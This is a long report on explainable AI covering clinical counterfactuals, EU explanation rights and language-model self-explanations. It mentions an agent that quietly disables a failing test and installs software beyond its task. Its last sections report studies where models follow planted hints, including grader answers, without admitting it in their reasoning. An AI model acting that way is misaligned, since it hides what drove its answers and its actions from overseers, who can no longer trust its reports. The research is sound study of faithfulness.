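The method of König and colleagues requires knowing what causes what. Their experiments assume correct causal knowledge, which they acknowledge is rarely available in practice. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though they can find actions that will probably work from a diagram of which features affect which.

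Hospitals are better placed than most organisations to know what will help, because medicine already tests which treatments work. The redesigned screen partly relied on this. Its advice on smoking came from outside guidelines, so doctors did not have to rely on the model's associations to believe that stopping would help. But a link to good advice does not validate the model's numbers. If the screen showed "vaccination: minus 4 points", that would be the change in the model's prediction, not the effect of vaccination on the patient's actual risk.

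Counterfactuals about the model are also useful for contesting a decision, which König and colleagues distinguish from recourse. Someone turned away from an event because of a high predicted Covid risk might learn that the prediction would have been lower for a different country of origin. They can't change where they come from, but they could use this information as grounds for a complaint. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a patient's predicted risk would be ten points lower at another address has a reason to doubt the prediction. Clinicians need this information to judge reliability, the fourth requirement, but the constraint that made the hospital's list more practical would hide it.

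The predictor should show two separate lists. The first would show which input changes alter the prediction, including changes nobody can make, to help clinicians check the model. The second would suggest treatments that suit the patient and are supported by separate evidence. Clinicians might find a combined list quicker to use, but they would be more likely to treat every influence on the score as a cause of illness.

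Acting on predictions can also change the data used to train the next model. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study how people's responses to a model's advice affect the model when it is retrained. If the advice leads people to game the model, for example by opening unused credit card accounts to raise a credit score, the model becomes less accurate and the old advice may stop working. The researchers look for a model that stays the same when retrained on people's responses. In tests on real and partly artificial credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. Their analysis covers linear models and assumes a known causal diagram, so it does not transfer directly to the hospital's neural network.

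The hospital would face a related problem even if nobody tried to fool the model. Suppose doctors give extra care to flagged patients and prevent many admissions. The new data will show fewer admissions among similar patients, and a retrained model may rate them as low-risk. Doctors could then withdraw the care that was keeping these patients well. To avoid this, the team would have to record which patients received extra care and account for it in training.

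### Later uses of the process and its guide

Liao and colleagues also tried the first half of the process on a crime-analysis product. Its users configured their own models and asked questions the question bank did not cover, such as what data a model needed. A later survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), singles out the guide as very helpful for choosing a technique.

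Researchers have since reused the pairing of questions with techniques more readily than the interviews. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) used the question bank as its main framework for choosing questions, and one group of participants clicked on a question to see its answer. Paterakis and colleagues made their own table of questions and methods, with a column naming the users who would benefit from each answer.

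Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that most interfaces make users choose an explanation technique, although few users know which one answers their question. They propose that a language model choose instead, while the person is using the system. The model would compare the question with types such as those in the question bank and pass it to a suitable technique. They built an example for medical images with four techniques but did not test it with users.

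This would spare clinicians from needing to know what SHAP is, but it could repeat the hospital team's translation problem. "What can I do for this patient?" looks like a "How to be that" question, so the software would return a counterfactual about the model. Vlases and Morrison define a user's uncertainty to include the reason for asking, and they suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before choosing an explanation. The hospital interviewers did much the same with their follow-up questions.

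Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tested such an interface but did not follow the question-driven process. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used a chat assistant and a conventional dashboard to examine predictions of heart disease. Both offered SHAP, counterfactuals and What if. In the chat version, a language model chose which function to run, and the software displayed the result through fixed templates. The language model did not receive the result, so it could not misreport an explanation. Participants found the chat easier to start with and clearer about single patients, while the dashboard let them see the whole model and one patient's case together. All three who gave interviews wanted a combination of the two. Five people are too few to show which version leads to better understanding.

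Other hospital projects ask clinicians to judge ready-made explanations instead of asking for their questions. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project. Future users of a system that recommends ventilator settings saw sketches of 17 kinds of explanation. They chose five, including a certainty display, a warning about unusual values and feature importance, but not counterfactuals. In the American risk predictor project, six of nine clinicians had asked "How to be that" questions, which counterfactuals answer. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because the ventilator system already recommends an action and the risk predictor did not. But people may also fail to recognise a sketch of a counterfactual as an answer to "What can I do?"

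The team put the certainty display and the warning on the main screen and the other three explanations on a second one. Four doctors found the second screen useful, while four nurses found it too detailed. The hospital predictor's nine participants also included doctors and research nurses, so counting all their questions together could hide a similar split.

Another weakness of ratings of finished explanations is that clinicians can rate an explanation as useful while accepting a doubtful prediction. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians rated three kinds of explanation for predictions of whether Covid patients needed a hospital bed. They preferred SHAP because it was simple, and explanations they found easy to understand also tended to get higher ratings for helping them decide. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions,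 although half of the predictions they saw didn't match what had happened to the patient. Showing the correct predictions first may have encouraged this trust.

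## A refused phone contract: which questions the law requires an answer to

The hospital team could choose which of its clinicians' questions to answer, but companies that make automated decisions about people in the European Union must answer some. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract that cost €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the right covers both how the decision was made and the result.

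### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made the assessment, so CK sent her request there. The court had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

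CK wanted to know how the agency had arrived at its assessment. The agency gave her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to disclose more. The agency went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It still gave CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had done enough. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced.

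The score also conflicted with the operator's decision, because it showed very good credit and the operator had refused CK for bad credit. The agency had apparently explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal. Her remaining question was why one calculation made her a good customer and another a bad one. This is close to the "Why P but Q?" form of why-question, which asks about two outputs that both occurred.

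The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information CK should receive. To illustrate the items on the list, suppose an agency gives up to 100 points for each of three factors and averages them, and an operator accepts anyone whose average is at least 50.

| Factor | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | 40 |
| Address | A district with many unpaid debts | 20 |
| Payment record | One unpaid bill of €60 | 30 |

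The applicant's score is (40 + 20 + 30) / 3 = 30, so the operator refuses. On the expert's list, the agency would have to disclose:

- the personal data, which are the entries in the middle column;
- the formula, which is the average of the three factors;
- the value for each factor, which here means 40, 20 and 30;
- the intervals that receive the same value, for example 40 points for everyone aged 18 to 25.

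The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after it calculated CK's. The list would let her check that the agency had applied the rule consistently, but it would contain other people's data.

### Neither a formula nor an excuse

The court held that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used. The court did not go through the expert's list item by item. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But the agency can't use the complexity of its procedure as a reason not to explain it.

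The expert's list is quite readable because it has only three factors. A list of 300 would technically answer the How question, but most people would learn nothing from it. The judgment does not stop a company from also supplying the formula, which someone would need to check the arithmetic.

The court also considered the word "meaningful", which differs between the law's official languages. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant", and the English and German words can suggest that information is either intelligible or of some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation that is easy to read but irrelevant would not meet the requirement.

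The court held that, for this kind of profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This leaves the choice to the national court and does not oblige companies to give such counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactual explanations partly with the GDPR in mind, and this part of the judgment gives their proposal some legal support.

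As in the loan example, a counterfactual alone could leave out reasons. In the scorecard, paying the bill would raise the payment record to, say, 90 points and the score to 50. Living in a better district would raise the address to 80 points and also raise the score to 50. A letter that mentioned only the bill probably would not meet the requirement that the applicant understand which of her data the agency used. A safer letter would list all the data used and then describe one or two such changes.

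Translated into question types, the main holdings look like this:

| What the court held | Question type | What CK could expect to learn |
|---|---|---|
| She can see her personal data and the credit profile itself | What, and Inputs | What the agency recorded and concluded about her |
| The agency must explain the procedure and principles it applied | How, as far as it concerns her data | How the agency turned her data into a credit rating |
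| She has a right to an explanation of the result | Why | Which of her data led to the bad rating |
| The agency must explain any difference between the score it sent her and the actual profile | Why P but Q | Why the two results disagreed |
| Describing the effect of different data may be enough | What if, or How to be that | Which changes would have altered the result |

The second row matters most for teams that use post-hoc explanations, because these may describe a procedure that the model did not apply to a particular customer. The court did not discuss such techniques, so it remains open how accurate an approximation has to be. But the phrase "actually applied" is close to what this field calls "faithful", and a company that sends customers a plausible explanation without checking it against the model takes a legal risk.

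### Who gets to see a trade secret

The Vienna court suspected that the agency's information was false. It asked what would stop a company from sending CK a wrong explanation if she had no way to check it.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice found this incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

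CK may therefore never see the agency's formula or its list of other customers' scores, but a judge could compare them with what the agency told her. This is a reasonable way to check whether an explanation is faithful, since few customers could audit a scoring model even with all the documents. But it depends on a dispute, and most people refused a €10 contract will not go to court. CK's case had already lasted years when the judgment sent it back to Vienna.

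A design team can prepare for this by keeping, for each decision, both the explanation the customer receives and a fuller record for an authority. The fuller record would include the model version, the input values and anything the company left out of the customer's explanation for secrecy. In the Freeletics process, the experts' model could similarly omit a feature without anyone noticing.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

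The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act adds a right for cases where AI informs a decision that a person may make. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text. The right applies to the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for recruitment, education and credit scoring, except those for critical infrastructure.

| | Article 15(1)(h), GDPR | Article 86, AI Act |
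|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the organisation processed | A person affected by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Which decisions | At least those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides |
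| Who must answer | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The deployer, which is the organisation using the system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

"The main elements of the decision" answer a Why question, but none of the six question types covers the system's role. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant whom a program ranked 140th out of 200. The applicant could reasonably want to know whether anyone read the application, or whether the recruiter looked only at the top 20. Feature attribution can't answer that, because the answer depends on how people used the ranking. Someone has to record how the organisation makes its decisions.

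Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR for a fully automated assessment. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published an argument that the Article 86 right may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for credit scores but is less convincing for recruitment, where a person usually makes the final decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

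Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, but it has little to apply to until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until that date. Credit assessment is among the postponed uses, as the National Law Review notes. The amendment does not mention Article 86, but the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides on the proposed amendment, explains that without the classification rules no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect. This reasoning still holds because the final law postponed the same rules.

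As of December 2026, nobody can use Article 86 in practice, and most people will have to wait another year. Some may wait longer, because the AI Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private employer that keeps using an unchanged recruitment program from 2026 might never owe a rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86.

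Companies also lack detailed guidance on how the two rights fit together. In June 2026, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *A view from Brussels* that EU bodies were preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act and could finish them by the end of the year.

### From legal duties to a team's tasks

The most practical guidance is *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, published in 2020 by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. It describes six types of explanation, which the right-hand column below applies to the invented scorecard.

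| Type | What it explains | Example for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Her address and an unpaid bill lowered her score most |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and who can review a decision | The name of a team that can reconsider the refusal |
| Data | Which data the organisation used, and how | The source and date of the record of the unpaid bill |
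| Fairness | How the organisation checks for bias and treats people equitably | How the score treats people from different districts |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | How often people with a score of 30 do pay |
| Impact | How the organisation considered the effects on people | What happens to people who can't get a contract |

Rationale corresponds to Why, and data and performance match categories in the XAI Question Bank. The others concern more than the model itself. Art historians using an image search engine also asked who was responsible for it, a question missing from the bank, so lawyers are not the only people who care about responsibility.

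For each type, the guidance separates explanations of the process from explanations of the outcome. A process explanation of fairness might describe the tests the agency ran before it introduced the score. An outcome explanation would describe to this applicant how the agency had treated people like her. An agency could easily give the first and skip the second, because it can write the first once and send it to everybody.

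The guidance then sets out six tasks:

1. Choose which types of explanation to prioritise, given the field, the use and the effect on people.
2. Collect and prepare data in a way that will support the explanations.
3. Build the system so that the team can extract the information each explanation needs.
4. Turn the system's reasons into reasons that people can understand and use.
5. Train the staff who will use its output.
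6. Decide how to build and present the explanation.

The order helps because it puts the choice of explanations before the choice of model. Scott and colleagues had given the same advice about MYCIN. If the credit agency doesn't store the source of each unpaid bill during the second task, nobody can add it to the letter during the sixth. The fifth task is easy to forget. A customer who phones about a refusal will speak to an employee, and a good explanation on the website doesn't help much if that employee can only read out the score.

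The tasks do not include asking the affected people for their questions, which the hospital team did. A team could combine the two approaches by interviewing refused applicants during the first task and using the six types to check for gaps.

The guidance is not a statutory code, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. Its legal parts are also dated, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's rules on automated decisions. The ICO then marked the guidance as under review, so teams should check for a revised version before relying on it. The six types and tasks depend less on the exact wording of the law. The 2025 judgment does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account.

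*Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann et al., 2020) offers nine broader principles. Three concern the general approach: plan for transparency from the start, treat it as a continuing process, and tailor communication to its audience. Three concern what to explain: the data and how the system processes them, the criteria for decisions and their justification, and the risks and what the organisation does about them. The last three concern accountability: allow inspection and audits, respond to people's questions, and report on the system. The principles are too general to determine what a refusal letter should contain, but the one about responding to questions fills a gap in the law, because a letter that meets every legal requirement may still leave the applicant with a question nobody anticipated.

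### Contesting the refusal or getting the phone

The court derived the right to an explanation mainly from the rights in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which lets people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest certain automated decisions. People can hardly use these rights without knowing the reasons for a decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must let a person "understand and challenge" the decision. A business manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) says people often need an explanation before they can take legal action or obtain compensation.

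People who use AI systems often want to know what to do next, like the clinicians who asked how to lower a patient's risk. A refused customer probably wants a phone more than a chance to contest the refusal, so the most useful answer for her may be that the operator accepts a deposit or sells prepaid contracts. Article 15(1)(h) does not require anyone to tell her this, because it is not information about the logic of the credit score.

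As with the hospital predictor, the two purposes call for different counterfactuals. Paying €60 could get the applicant her phone, but to contest the refusal she may most need to know how her address affected the decision. She could then argue that her neighbours' debts reveal nothing about her, or that the agency has put her in the wrong district.

The word "actionable" can hide this difference because it is used in two ways. In research on algorithmic recourse, it usually describes a change that would lead to a better result. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), uses it for information that helps people recognise a violation and complain. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and, if they refuse to explain, to give reasons within a short deadline. Both proposals would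 help people who don't know what to ask, or don't know that a high-risk system was involved.

BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers spot biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight. That is a lot to expect from a letter written by the company at fault. An applicant can notice that the unpaid bill isn't hers, but she can't tell from one refusal whether the score is biased against her district. Detecting that bias requires comparing many decisions, which an authority or a consumer organisation can do more easily. The individual explanation can still help them by prompting the complaint that starts an investigation.

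A company could test whether its letters help people challenge a refusal, using methods like those researchers use to test understanding. It could show people made-up refusal letters, some based on an error such as a wrong address or another person's debt, and count how many readers find the error and know where to report it. Asking readers whether the letter was clear would be easier, but a clear letter can still leave out the item that was wrong.

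One letter can serve both purposes if it keeps them separate. Suppose the €60 bill belongs to a previous tenant. If the letter only recommended paying it, the applicant would probably get her phone, but she would have paid someone else's debt, and the false record might remain in her file. The letter should therefore give the source of the bill and explain how to dispute it before saying that paying would change the result.

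## Language models and agents: asking a system to explain itself

A chatbot will reply to almost any question a user types, including follow-up questions that a refusal letter can't answer. Chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and works through a task in many steps. When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN printed a rule it was using at that moment. A language model asked why it gave an answer writes new text, which isn't guaranteed to describe what produced that answer.

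### What programmers asked about generated code

Most of the systems behind the XAI Question Bank choose among a limited set of outputs, such as a risk level or a species. Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, studied what people want to know when the output is code. They held nine online workshops with 43 people at a large technology company. The paper calls all of them software engineers, but only 17 had that job title. The others were mostly researchers, data scientists and software architects.

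Each workshop covered one of three tasks: translating code into another programming language, completing code, or writing code from an English description. Participants read about Alex, an imaginary engineer whose team has just received an AI tool, and saw real output from the models of the time. The translated code contained a subtle bug, which the facilitator pointed out. Participants then wrote down everything Alex might want to know, grouped similar questions and voted for the most important.

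Sun and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 categories. The table lists them from most to least common, with some of the examples shortened.

| Category | Example | Earlier lists that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | How specific does my request need to be? | Lim and Dey's only |
| Output | Will the tool also write automated tests? | Question bank |
| How | How exactly does it generate code? | Question bank |
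| Performance | How correct is the translation? | Question bank |
| How to be that | How can I get more efficient code? | Question bank |
| Control | Can I choose which packages it uses? | Lim and Dey's only |
| Why and Why not | Why didn't my input work? | Question bank |
| Data | Where does the training code come from? | Question bank |
| System requirements and impact | Can I use it in a closed-source project? | Neither |
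| Limitations | What situations does it not cover? | Neither |
| What if | What happens if the input is invalid? | Question bank |

Input questions made up about 16% of the total. Someone who asks for code writes the input themselves, whereas a loan applicant fills in a fixed form, and the result depends heavily on how they write it. Questions about input, control and "How to be that" help users get better code, so they belong to Norman's gulf of execution.

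Limitations, one of the two new categories, partly overlaps with the question bank, which already asks what kind of mistake a system is likely to make but lists this under Performance. Why may also have ranked low because participants were new to the tool. IBM's designers had said that Why questions tend to come later, after a surprising result, so engineers who had used the tool for a month might ask Why more often.

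Participants also commented on sketches of possible explanations. One sketch put a wavy line under code where the model's uncertainty was high, and participants wanted to know the reason for the uncertainty and what the alternatives were. Another sketch highlighted the parts of the input that had most influenced a selected piece of code. This is a form of Why answer, but participants mostly saw it as a guide to rewriting their input. One said, "I can go back and try tweaking this part of the input".

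### What users want to know about agents

An agent's user has to judge a series of actions as well as a result. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to correct the dates on a hotel's booking website. The agent corrects them, but also installs a newer version of a software library and switches off a test that kept failing. Besides "What did it do?" and "Why?", the programmer needs to ask "What else did it do?", a question that goes back to the 2009 work on context-aware applications. While the agent is still working, the programmer may also want to know what it will do next.

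Users of current agents have run into such surprises. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes people who asked an agent for slides and found it writing code to make them. One person had not expected slides "all in HTML", the language of web pages, and another felt left out of the process. In another task, an agent recommended courses that did not exist. The user would have preferred it to say it didn't know, or to link to a page with the information.

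In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants liked seeing an agent's work divided into steps, each with an explanation, because this made it easier to check. But the explanations often left out what they wanted to know. One participant complained that the agent did not say why it had picked one option from several. That is a Why not question, which a fixed explanation can easily miss. Three participants wanted to ask follow-up questions.

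*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five questions that an agent's interface should answer: what the agent is doing now, why it made a decision, which tools it used and with what inputs, where the user should intervene, and whether the user can undo an action. The list does not come from a study of users, but it is useful because the last two questions fall outside the six question types. They matter for agents because an agent may already have acted on a mistake, for example by sending an email, whereas a wrong diagnosis on a screen has no effect until someone acts on it.

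Showing every step as it happens would answer several of these questions in principle. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that ChatGPT's agent mode shows so many steps that users can't review them, which may make people less willing to supervise. They suggest more discussion of the goal before the agent starts, and short warnings about particular parts of the work, for example that the agent relied on few sources. They have not tested these suggestions, but nine reasons were enough to overwhelm Laksa's users, and an agent can easily take several times as many steps.

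### Turning a typed question into a calculation

Laksa's users also had trouble choosing the right question from a menu. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) present a system that lets people type questions in their own words, in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. TalkToModel answers questions about models that use tables of data to make predictions, such as a patient's risk of diabetes. Its language model only translates the user's question into a command, which ordinary software then runs on the model that made the prediction.

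The system works in five steps:

1. It builds a small command language for the data, with operations such as "filter", "change" and "predict" and the names of the features.
2. It fills 687 sentence templates with these names and typical values, which produces 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of a question and its command.
3. The language model trains on these pairs.
4. When a user types a question, the language model writes the command. For example, a question about the three most important features for people older than 35 becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". The software blocks any word that the command language does not allow at that point.
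5. The software runs the command and puts the result into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance.

If the user then asks "What if they were twenty years older?", the command reuses the last filter, so "they" still means people over 35. It then adds 20 years to each person's age and predicts again.

Most of the report's question types have their own operation or combination of operations:

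| Question type | What TalkToModel does |
|---|---|
| Why | Ranks the features that mattered most for the prediction |
| Why not | Ranks the features that matter for the other outcome |
| What if | Changes the values and predicts again |
| How to be that | Searches for changes that give the other outcome |
| How | Ranks the features over all the data and looks for features that interact |
| Performance | Measures accuracy, or summarises typical mistakes as rules |

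Slack and colleagues checked 31 core questions from the question bank and found that TalkToModel's command language could express 30 of them. TalkToModel doesn't necessarily answer all 30 well, though. It answers Why not questions with another ranking of features, so the user still has to work out why the model predicted one outcome rather than the other.

For Why questions, TalkToModel calculates several feature attributions with LIME and SHAP and chooses one automatically. It takes the k features that an attribution ranks highest, adds random noise to them many times and measures how far the prediction moves:

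score(k) = average of | f(x) − f(x + noise in the top k features) |

It adds up the scores for k = 1, 2 and so on, up to half the number of features. It then picks the attribution with the highest total, because disturbing the features that matter should change the prediction most. Users get a basic check of faithfulness without having to know that the techniques can disagree.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with the dashboard.

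| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

These gains are large partly because the dashboard was hard to navigate. Nearly half of the mistakes people made with it came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. Answering them took several steps in the right order. The researchers supplied the questions, so the study doesn't show what people would have asked. Only about half of the machine-learning group said they would rather use TalkToModel in future, and one preferred to look at the data directly.

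A system like this can also misread a question and give a correct answer to a different one. On test questions for three datasets, the best language model wrote exactly the right command 64% to 77% of the time. For combinations of operations that were not in its training examples, this fell to between 24% and 51%. TalkToModel partly protects users by restating the question in its reply. For example, if the reply states that a result covers people over 30 whose body mass index has increased by 10, a user who meant only one patient can notice the mistake.

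Language models are much better now than in 2022 and would probably misread far fewer questions. But the heart-disease chat assistant that Barbu and colleagues tested in 2026 still used the same division of labour.

### Whether a model mentions a planted hint

This design works because the language model and the model it explains are separate. When someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the same model writes both the answer and the explanation. Researchers usually can't look up the true reason to compare it with the explanation, so they plant a reason.

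Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. Researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D, and the model now answers D. The professor's opinion very probably caused the change. If the model's explanation of its new answer discusses only the chemistry, it omits the deciding reason.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers influenced models without appearing in their written reasoning. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened or corrupted models' written reasoning and found that the final answer depended on it more in some tasks than in others. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

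Young gave a similar test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Five of the hints were text, and these caused 10,276 switches. The sixth only reordered the options, so the check for acknowledgement did not cover it.

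| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hint was an earlier statement or someone else's opinion, the two kinds of pressure most common in ordinary conversation. Young's hints were more explicit, so the higher overall figure does not mean that models have become more open since 2025.

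The result also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said", gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3% for the expert's opinion, compared with 53.9% from Claude Sonnet 4. A model's output can mention the professor without indicating that the professor's opinion determined the answer, which is what a user who asks Why needs to know.

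Users may not even see the model mention the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, but the final answer did so only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Many products hide the reasoning, so their users can miss the best clue to why the model answered as it did.

Tests of this kind include only cases where the hint mattered, so a model that cited the hint every time would get a perfect score. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, added cases in which the hint agreed with what the model would have said anyway. They sampled each model ten times with the hint and ten times without it to find out whether the hint mattered, then asked the model why it had given its answer. The hint was either the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute or a cue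 in an exam question.

| Source of the explanation | User's opinion blamed when it mattered / when it didn't | Exam cue blamed when it mattered / when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% / 0% | 38% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training on explanations | 61% / 31% | 70% / 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversation | 100% / 100% | 91% / 36% |

Before training, Qwen's explanations never attributed its verdict to the user's opinion. Training it on explanations backed by experiments helped, but its explanations then attributed the verdict to the opinion in nearly a third of the cases where the opinion had made no difference. Claude Opus 4.8's explanations of Qwen's verdicts always attributed them to the user's opinion, so they could not show whether the opinion had mattered. After training, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did much the same, attributing its verdict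 to the opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of cases where it had not. A test that included only the first set of cases would have rated its explanations as highly faithful.

### Whether an explanation predicts the next answer

Planted hints are artificial, and newer models are less easily swayed by them. Another test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, which makes it a What if test of the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran it as follows:

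1. Ask a model whether a patient has heart disease, and why.
2. Take another patient from the same data who differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. Show a second model, the predictor, the first patient and the answer, and have it guess what the first model will say about the other patient. Do this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Ask the first model about the other patient and check both guesses.

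The predictor has to guess the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The instructions in a related study, Hase and Potts (2026), *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, remind the predictor that the model is sometimes wrong. Without this reminder, a predictor might give its own diagnosis instead.

Mayne and colleagues measure the share of avoidable errors that the explanations remove:

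gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A negative gain would mean that the explanations mislead.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, work, income and moral dilemmas. The explanations helped for every model, by 11% to 36.5%. The average gain across models was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would hit four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept the car going straight and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

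Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. A user who reads one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of these misleading ones.

Most of the benefit of these explanations came from having a sensible account of the answer, whichever model wrote it, so it may have little to do with self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by another company's model that had given the same answer. The replacements produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that they contain some information another model lacks.

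These predictors were language models, so the gains don't directly show how much people would learn. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with both people and models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit when they looked at surprising behaviour in mostly real conversations. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was explaining some code with a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. Gemma had relied on what the names suggested, even though its step-by-step calculation was correct.

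For behaviour like this, explanations from models that had not been trained to explain themselves did not help any of five predictors. Models with that training gave confident, specific reasons that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the reasons were often wrong. These results probably differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the cases differ. A model's reasons for predicting heart disease are usually the ones anybody would expect, but the reason for an odd mistake is often one nobody would guess. This is a problem for designers, because people mostly ask Why when something has surprised them.

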